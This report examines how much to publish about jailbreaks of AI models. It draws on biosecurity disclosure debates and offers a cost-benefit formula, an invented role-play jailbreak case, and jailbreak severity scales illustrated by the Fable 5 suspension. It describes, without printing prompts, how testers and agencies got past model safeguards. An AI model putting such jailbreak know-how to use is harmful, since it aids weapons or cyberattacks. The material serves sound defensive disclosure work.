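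*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The arrangement meets part of *Nature*'s 2012 objection, because a standing committee now judges who may see the work. It is harder to know whether the recipients will keep it confidential. Microsoft gives no figures for applications, refusals or leaks, and doesn't discuss the export-control rules that caused so much trouble in the bird flu case.

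Others want to apply tiers to the design tools, which would restrict the means of producing dangerous designs as well as the results. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the security nonprofit NTI, proposes stricter access for riskier tools, balanced against the need to give researchers fair access.

#### How well the patches worked

In a follow-up published in July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four patched tools on short fragments of DNA, which are harder to screen than whole genes because they contain less information. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths and added about 170,000 fragments from harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

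Two of the tools performed about as well on fragments of around 50 nucleotides (the letters of the DNA code) as on complete sequences. US guidance from 2024 asked for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommended 50 only from October 2026. The third tool missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions from the same makers did better.

These results are encouraging, but the test was favourable to the tools. The researchers had picked sequences that at least three of the four tools already flagged when complete. They could therefore measure how much detection drops when the software screens only a fragment, but not how many complete designs it misses. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use such software.

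The paper identifies the toolmakers only as Providers 1 to 4, so a DNA company choosing a tool can't tell which is weakest. Leaving the chatbots anonymous, as the GAO did, has the same drawback.

Wittmann and colleagues expect the patches to become less effective as design tools improve, because the software still looks for resemblance to known threats. They are somewhat reassured by a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools it tested may not yet produce proteins that both work and look unfamiliar enough to escape patched software. Software that predicted what a sequence does would not depend on resemblance, but no such system is ready for use.

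A patch also does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that screening must be compulsory. A bill in the US Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require it.

### Does secrecy make people safer?

Lewis and colleagues think these decisions involve more than a simple trade between openness and secrecy, because the danger of a piece of information depends partly on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any easily discovered fact, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But the same fact may get unskilled attackers past an obstacle that would otherwise stop them, which matters more when there are many of them. Chatbots have very many unskilled users, which is a reason for caution about publishing even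 a jailbreak that any expert could have found.

The paper offers several other ways to judge a hazard, beginning with uplift, or how much the information would help an attacker. Many attacks need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous one to publish. Information is also more hazardous if it can make up for something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. The hazard can grow after publication if a necessary technique becomes cheaper. When it is unclear how dangerous information is, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard could do more harm than overestimating it.

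Critics respond that secrecy hinders preparedness. Health officials can't plan for a threat they haven't heard of, and well-meaning scientists may run into the same danger by accident. In 2001, researchers in Australia published the discovery that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government relied heavily on the risk of accidents to justify publication, since another group might have made a similar change to a more dangerous virus without realising what could happen. Some experts also thought the paper was useful because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which is caused by a related virus, and so prompted work on drugs.

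The same objection applies to tiered access, because an approval process that works well for a long research project could be too slow in the first days of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post, raises this concern about a proposed system of security levels for biological data, although its author finds the general case for such systems compelling.

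Lewis and colleagues accept that secrecy has these drawbacks, but argue that the value of a warning has to be weighed against the worst that could follow from giving it. For the botulinum toxin, the worst case was a new terrorist weapon that would be difficult to spread widely, so they think at least limited disclosure of the sequence may have been better. For mousepox, the worst case was the release of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop, which would threaten civilisation, so the wish to raise the alarm is a weaker justification for publishing.

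Lewis and colleagues' other reply is that disclosure can be partial. A journal can check who receives the sensitive material, or a paper can describe a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it. They concede that these measures also have drawbacks, and that obscurity offers less protection as the science becomes easier to follow.

Partial disclosure works best when a warning is useful without the method. With its first recommendation on H5N1, the NSABB hoped governments could learn that the virus might become more contagious without learning how to make it so. But the board wanted to remove the details of the particular mutations, which anyone looking for them in wild birds needed. Partial disclosure is easier for jailbreaks because customers can act on a warning without the prompt.

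### US policy on dual-use research

Both the NSABB and Lewis and colleagues would rather deal with the danger before an experiment than argue about the paper afterwards. US policy has moved in that direction since March 2012, when the government told its agencies to review the research they fund on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The NIH found 785 projects that used them and judged only ten to be of concern, seven of which involved influenza. If an agency could not reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it.

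The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets the current rules. Issued on 20 July, it replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and has one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Another is re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent, which could cover work like the horsepox synthesis. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

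Research that might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal money, but only after an independent body has checked that it follows the rules. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern.

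The rules on publication are much weaker. If a journal asks authors to declare this kind of research, the authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of their institution's review. The policy encourages journals to set up procedures for reviewing such papers and suggests that they might review these papers more strictly than usual, but it requires neither. It also tells research institutions not to release information that would compromise national security.

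Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and much will depend on it. Infectious disease experts raise a more basic objection in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), warning that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Critics of secrecy make the same argument against withholding results, but it is stronger against restrictions on research, which can prevent the results from being produced at all.

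AI developers and governments could not copy this approach for jailbreaks. A government may keep a dangerous virus from ever existing by declining to fund an experiment. But the weakness a jailbreak tester looks for is already in a product people use, whether or not anyone funds the test.

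## Deciding which parts of a finding to publish

A jailbreak tester can decide how much to tell the public about each part of a finding.

### Comparing costs and benefits

A short formula compares the benefits of publishing one part of a finding with the harm it could do:

> V = (F + R + A) − (N × Δp × H)

- **V** is the net value of publishing the part. If V is negative, the part should stay out of the public report.
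- **F** is the benefit of faster or better fixes.
- **R** is the benefit of the research that the part makes possible.
- **A** is the benefit of public accountability, for example when customers choose a safer product.
- **N** is the number of people who would try to misuse the part and would not otherwise obtain it.
- **Δp** is the increase in each such person's chance of succeeding.
- **H** is the harm that one success would cause, in the same units as the benefits.

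F, R and A measure only what publication adds to a private report. Once the developer has the exact prompt, publishing it does little to speed up the fix, so F is close to zero for the prompt. If the developer is slow, publishing the claim and the success rate puts pressure on the developer without giving anyone a working attack.

The estimate of harm follows common practice in risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of misuse from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. A companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also accounts for AI helping attackers launch more attacks or target better-defended victims. The simple formula would underestimate the harm from publishing a prompt that helped in either way.

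Nobody can measure N or Δp precisely for a real jailbreak, but the formula is still useful. The parts of a finding differ so much that rough estimates are often enough to decide which to publish. The formula also requires anyone who calls a detail harmless to say which number they think is small.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, allows staff to withhold information that "would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit", especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system.

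In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe how they decided what to publish from a test of eight open-weight models. They treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm, which means choosing a high H. They also asked whether attackers lack information or material resources. If attackers mainly lack materials, publishing information adds little to Δp.

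The benchmark gives an overall grade for each of the eight models, and results for each category of attack pooled across all of them. The attack prompts and code are not public, but auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

Accuracy also affected the decision. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues withheld these results because they could not give adequate margins of error, but they expect to publish them later. They had only 24 starting prompts per type of harm, and their automated judge made too many mistakes. A doubtful number has a low A in the formula because customers may choose the wrong product because of it.

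### Whether publication favours defenders

In software security, people often argue that openness helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tentatively conclude that this is less true of AI research. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version of the model to show that holding it back was futile.

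Shevlane and Dafoe assume that publication mostly helps attackers who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Attackers can often find software flaws themselves, which limits the damage from publishing one, but scientific discoveries are harder to make. Jailbreaks are closer to software flaws, since hobbyists find them too. But as FAR.AI's leaderboard showed, universal jailbreaks are much harder to find in the best-defended models, so publishing one for such a model would help many more attackers.

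The next premise is that defenders gain only if a good defence exists. Programmers can often write a complete patch for a software flaw within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits ordinary social life. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and the habit of trusting a familiar voice is hard to change. This premise fits jailbreaks less well, because the weakness is in a product that the developer can change. But the change may be incomplete, and it does nothing about instructions that have already leaked.

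A defence also has to reach everyone who needs it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. This example is a poor argument for secrecy about a hosted chatbot, which its developer can update centrally. It applies better to open-weight models, because developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

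Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that defenders can rely on detecting AI misuse, since attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical if using it means monitoring people's calls, as it does for faked voices. Jailbreak classifiers are easier to deploy because the developer already handles every request to a hosted model, but attackers can still look for ways past them by trial and error.

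The last premise is that defenders are often large technology companies that could make the discovery themselves, so publication teaches them little. This is doubtful for jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers, for example, found one in Fable 5 that Anthropic had missed. But a developer learns as much from a private report as from a public one, so this objection adds little to the case for publishing.

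The argument is strongest for open-weight models and weakest for a hosted model with a working fix. It also applies more to some parts of a finding than to others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that ready-made code helps less capable attackers most, while a scientific insight helps those who could almost have reached it alone. The exact prompt is like the code, and the class of technique is closer to the insight. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a part that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

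### "It is already on the internet"

Some people argue that publishing hazardous material adds no risk because anyone who wants it can already get it. That is plausible for general knowledge. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the broad strategies that worked, since earlier papers had already described them. It withholds the exact wording because that could help attackers without much benefit to research.

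The study's author also did not notify any of the companies concerned, reasoning that the strategies were widely known. That does not follow, because a developer may know about a strategy without knowing which versions of it get past its own safeguards.

The argument is weaker for hazardous outputs. An answer with no new facts can still save an attacker a lot of work, because the model has picked out the relevant facts from a mass of irrelevant or mistaken material. It may also have corrected the attacker's errors and adapted the advice to the attacker's equipment and skills.

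In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems and compared those who could use language models with those who had only the rest of the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. This gap suggests that whether information is publicly available is not all that matters.

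The models may have helped mainly by correcting errors. Major error correction appeared much more often in the answers of people who used models, while independent explanation and research did not change significantly. Selection also seems to matter, because when the researchers gave everyone the key published paper for one virology task, the people with models did no better than the others. That result is shaky, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

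A laboratory trial found much less uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see hands-on techniques demonstrated.

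So Δp may be small when an attack requires laboratory skill, and larger when someone can carry it out entirely on a computer. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may help more. The studies also let people ask the model follow-up questions. Readers can do that with a working jailbreak prompt but not with a published output, so the results are more relevant to publishing the prompt.

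### "Attackers will find it anyway"

Estimates of how often two people find the same software flaw vary widely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of a private collection of undisclosed flaws. Outsiders had less than a 1% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days and a 5.7% chance within a year, although 40% of the flaws became public over the lifetime of the dataset. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7% in its data, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

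The true rates are probably higher. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that RAND counted only rediscoveries that became public and not the worrying ones, which governments and criminals keep secret.

AI is also making rediscovery more common. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo. He cited this as support for treating any flaw found by a language model as already public. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

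Delaying publication has some value even when attackers often rediscover jailbreaks on their own. Suppose a developer needs 45 days to fix a jailbreak. If the finder publishes the prompt immediately, every attacker can use it for 45 days. Now suppose the finder keeps it private, and there is a one-in-three chance that an attacker discovers it during that time, on average halfway through. The expected exposure is then 7.5 days, and at first only one attacker has the prompt. The advantage shrinks if attackers share what they find.

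The chance that someone else will rediscover a flaw is a better argument for fixing it quickly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, notes that a slower fix gives other people more time to find the same flaw. A long embargo therefore protects less than its length suggests, because others can find the flaw before it ends.

A related argument for publishing is that another researcher will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. Because a group that holds back alone may achieve little, researchers have a reason to agree on common rules.

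### How harmless details combine

How much one detail helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker knows. Suppose that reconstructing a jailbreak requires three choices, with 20, 15 and 10 options. There are 3,000 combinations, which would take 60 days to try at 50 attempts a day. A report that reveals the right option for one choice still leaves at least 150 combinations. But if three reports each reveal a different choice, the attacker needs only one attempt, even though each author could honestly say that their own report kept a lot secret.

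Experts pieced together Kaminsky's DNS flaw in much the same way. Language models make this easier, and Bagnall warns that they help people turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack.

A tester needs to check the whole report against what is already public, including the developer's release notes and the tester's own earlier posts. If together they reveal too much, making one detail less precise may be enough. Pooling results can also help. The MLCommons benchmark pools its results for each category of attack, so readers cannot look up which category works best against a particular model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants favoured a similar approach to risk models, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios reserved for trusted technical bodies.

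### An invented example

In this invented example, a tester uses one role-play technique to ask Model X, a hosted chatbot, 100 questions about a type of weapon. A vetted specialist judges 62 of the answers usable. The tester reports this privately, the developer adds a classifier, and a retest produces one usable answer out of 100.

The tester now has to decide what to publish. One successful misuse would cause 1,000,000 points of harm, and 500 potential attackers would learn about the finding only from the public report. Of these, 300 already know the class of technique, so N is 200 for that part. The last column shows what happens if the retest finds that the fix has failed. Δp is then ten times as high for every part except the output, which an attacker can use without the model, and the benefits stay the same.

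| Part | N | Δp (chances in a million) | Cost | Benefit | If the fix works | If the fix fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 500 | 1 | 500 | 8,000 | Publish | Publish |
| Success rate | 500 | 1 | 500 | 6,000 | Publish | Publish |
| Test conditions | 500 | 1 | 500 | 7,000 | Publish | Publish |
| Class of technique | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Publish | Withhold |
| Exact prompt | 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 4,000 | Withhold | Withhold |
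| Output | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | Withhold | Withhold |

Only the decision about whether to publish the class of technique changes, because the estimated harm from publishing it rises from 2,000 to 20,000. The prompt stays private even after a successful fix, since it might work on other companies' models. Publishing the prompt would be right only if the tester had overestimated the harm by a factor of more than 12. For the output, that factor is 500.

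The tester also has to consider the four publishable parts together. Their benefits add up to 26,000 points, and their harms, counted separately, add up to only 3,500. But suppose the test conditions name the classifier that failed, and a reader who also knows the class of technique could use this to reconstruct the jailbreak. If the combination gives each of the 500 attackers an added chance of 60 in a million, the harm is 30,000 points, which outweighs the benefits. The tester can avoid this by telling the public only that the standard safeguards were on.

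A public report should also account for what it leaves out. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. For each restriction, a review committee would record:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
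- which level of disclosure applies
- when to reconsider the decision

A public log would then list the committee members' names and what kind of material they had withheld, at what level and until when. Someone working alone may not be able to convene a committee but can still answer the five questions.

The two versions of the invented report below assume that the fix works. The private version leaves out two variants of the prompt so that the tester can use them to check the fix independently. Transluce's policy also allows this precaution.

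| | Private report to the developer | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One technique unlocks answers about [type of weapon] | One technique got Model X to give hazardous answers about a type of weapon |
| Success rate | 62 of 100 answers usable, with a score for each question | 62 of 100 answers usable before the fix, 1 of 100 after it |
| Class of technique | Role-play, with notes on [why it works] | Role-play |
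| Test conditions | [Exact version], [dates and times], [classifiers switched on], [attempts per question] | Model X in [month and year], with standard safeguards on; one specialist judged the answers |
| Exact prompt | [Encrypted file], with two variants held back for retesting | Withheld |
| Output | [Encrypted samples], with the specialist's assessment | Withheld |
| Note on withheld material | Two prompt variants, available after the retest | Prompt and outputs withheld because they could help someone build a weapon; vetted researchers may apply to [contact]; next review on [date]; decision by [names] |

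## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When a public report leaves out the prompt and the output, readers need another way to judge how serious the jailbreak is. They could use a severity rating, but in June 2026 the AI industry had not agreed on how to rate jailbreaks, and a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore most of what kept its users from using those abilities.

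Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the safeguards with the White House, according to administration officials cited in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* reports that he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model, but warns that its material is mostly second-hand press reporting. CyberScoop describes the document that alarmed the administration as a threat intelligence report from Amazon.

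Officials then tried, in several tense calls, to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic has disputed a claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unavailable because of a wellness retreat. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

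Accounts differ on how much evidence the government had. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. It complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence", though by that evening it had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Neither that day's statement nor the timeline Anthropic published on 30 June gives the date the company received the report or the sender, so it is unclear from them whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government, as coordinated disclosure calls for.

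The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording is consistent with either side's view of how serious the jailbreak was.

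### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic's case rests mainly on its own tests. On 12 June it said that the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that the technique was little more than an ordinary software-maintenance request. When it later compared Fable 5 with other models, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, wrote the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work, which its classifiers block only as a precaution.

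The company also did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This judgement is about the safeguards in general, and the public has it secondhand from Anthropic. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber says in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* that CAISI verified the new classifier's blocking rate of over 99%, but Anthropic's post does not claim that CAISI verified this rate.

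Officials believed the model was a security risk because people could get around its guardrails. The administration stressed that the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the episode when they argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains.

CNAS points to Anthropic's model card, which reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also got past Fable 5's safeguards. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a government had some reason to doubt that the safeguards would hold.

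Anthropic's July list of what Fable 5 should block also partly conflicts with its account of the Amazon report. The list classes finding flaws that other models can find as a low-risk use, which supports the company's description. But it classes exploit development as a high-risk use, which the classifiers are supposed to stop. The 12 June statement mentions only the flaws, and the exploit code first appears in the 30 June account.

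Much of the disagreement is about what the comparison with other models measured. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report, and if its results are right, those outputs gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison did not test what the same technique would have produced on a harder target, where Fable 5 should do better than weaker models. A careful tester may deliberately choose known, minor flaws to avoid creating a new hazard, and the outputs will then show no uplift however powerful the technique is. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but it describes no tests on harder targets.

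So Anthropic's claim about the outputs is credible, but officials still had good reason to worry about the technique. That doesn't settle whether they were justified in issuing an emergency order, which was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. CNAS blames the lack of a standing process. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Testing variants would have addressed the question that Anthropic's comparison left open.

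### Anthropic's draft scale

When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a shared scoring system and response playbook. Developers had no agreed criteria for which findings were most urgent, and governments had none for when to step in.

The draft that Anthropic published in July is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater works out the level as follows:

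1. **Score the capability gain from 0 to 4.** This is Anthropic's term for uplift. If the score is 0, the rating stops at CJS-0.
2. **Score three other axes.** These are the breadth of the gain, the ease of turning the technique into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.
3. **Add the four scores.** The total gives a provisional level.
4. **Consider raising the level.** Raters may go above the provisional level but never below it.

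A rater might raise the severity level because a single output is very dangerous, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

Two of the axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already skilled in hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes hours of clever prompting but then produces expert-level attacks scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

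Anthropic does not explain why it adds the scores, but a plausible reason is that adding points is a simple way to estimate expected harm. Expected harm is roughly the number of people who can use a jailbreak, times the help it gives each of them, times the damage they could do. If each extra point stands for multiplying one of these factors, adding the points multiplies the factors together. But a sum can be high even when one factor is zero, so adding alone could give a high score to a famous, effortless jailbreak that helped nobody. Anthropic prevents this for capability gain, the axis where it matters most, by stopping the scoring when the gain is zero.

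### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed to it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. It also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari.

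The forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions. Capability gain and capability scope make up its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The table lists these dimensions beside Anthropic's axes.

| Dimension | CJS, from Anthropic | Forum's framework, as described by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
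| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. Higher: more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: one action or target, with no way to adapt it. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Low: much skilled prompting and many retries. High: works on the first or second try | 0: an expert must steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
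| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full score: public, or nearly as easy to get | 0: needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

The forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. A jailbreak offering very large uplift therefore stays serious even if it is hard to find and use, and one offering little uplift cannot be rated critical just because it is easy. Anthropic's draft has no such maximum once capability gain is above zero, so a modest but very easy jailbreak could rate higher on its scale than on the forum's.

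That difference matters for jailbreaks that give a little help to a great many people. The forum's ceiling would limit their rating, and Anthropic's definition of capability gain also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. For a product with millions of unskilled users, both choices risk underrating a jailbreak that is of little interest to experts.

The forum holds that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful and should be handled under the platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

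### Scoring the Amazon report

The scores below are illustrative, not official. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain, so the other dimensions don't affect the rating. Under the less favourable reading, the technique would also have worked on hard targets and would have given Fable 5's users much of Mythos 5's skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

| Dimension | CJS, Anthropic's facts | CJS, less favourable | Forum, Anthropic's facts | Forum, less favourable |
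|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Not scored | Moderate | No effect | 1 |
| Ease of use in an attack | Not scored | High | No effect | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Not scored | 0 or full | No effect | 2 |
| Result | CJS-0, Informational | Serious; level depends on discoverability | Lowest rating | 8 points out of 12 |

The scope score is low because finding a flaw and showing how to exploit it are closely related tasks, though an attacker could repeat them on many programs. The ease-of-use score is high because Anthropic described the technique as an ordinary request, but it is below the forum's maximum because a novice would still have to turn a demonstration into a working attack.

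Anthropic's draft gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is easy enough to find and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but it does not specify which score applies when both are true. Amazon's technique arguably meets both conditions, since its researchers had it within two days of the release and took it to officials rather than the public.

A middle reading is that the exploit code saved an attacker only a little work, which would make capability gain 1. The forum's ceiling would presumably keep the rating low, but the high score for ease could raise it under Anthropic's rules.

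Anthropic and the government could therefore each have used either scale to support their position in June. The technique would get the lowest rating or a serious one depending entirely on whether it worked on harder targets, which testers would have to determine. Using a scale can at least help the two sides see that this is where they disagree.

### How publication changes the rating

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak and keeps it private. On the forum's dimensions it scores 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 2 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery, for a total of 5. The tester decides that 5 is moderate and publishes the prompt. Anyone can now look it up, so ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8. If the tester also releases a script that automates the attack, ease of deployment rises to 3 and the total to 9. The rating that made publication seem acceptable is out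 of date as soon as the prompt appears, even though the model has not changed.

Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its severity on Anthropic's scale, since a single post can take its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum. The exception on both scales is a jailbreak with zero capability gain, because publication doesn't make it any more useful.

Anyone using a severity rating to decide what to publish should rate the jailbreak twice, first as it is now and then as it would be after the planned report. The second rating should account for any fix. If a new classifier reliably blocks the prompt, capability gain on that model falls, and publication may no longer raise the overall rating much. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can run them without the classifier.

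A report can make a jailbreak easier to rediscover even if it leaves out the prompt. Anthropic's 12 June statement presumably did this when it briefly described Amazon's technique to show how ordinary it was. The immediate risk was small because Anthropic was taking Fable 5 offline that day. CNAS proposes a rating with a "diffusion" axis that treats openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a prompt as different degrees of spread. This distinction makes the rating more useful to someone choosing which parts of a finding to release.

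Giving a jailbreak a lower score because it is secret can also reward people for publicising it. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets a discoverability score of 0 if a trusted researcher reports it privately, but the full score if someone posts it on social media. If developers fix the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, the researcher who reported privately waits longer for a fix. Anthropic's raters can correct for this by raising the level, but they don't have to. It would be safer to base the deadline for a fix on the score the jailbreak would get if it leaked.

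The rating itself can help an attacker. A high score for ease of deployment with a middling one for discovery means that a simple, powerful technique exists and that someone willing to search could find it. Until the jailbreak is fixed, publishing only the overall level is usually enough, and the separate scores can go to the developer.

### Beyond cyberattacks

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so they cannot rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. Changing the examples would not be enough to make them fit. Anthropic's ease axis measures skill with language models, whereas laboratory skill and materials may be the main obstacle to a biological attack. The breadth axis would also mislead, because a jailbreak that yielded only one correct recipe for a weapon would score very low, even though nobody could patch the recipe as they would a software flaw. Raters would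 have to rely mostly on Anthropic's rule that a single output can justify a higher level.

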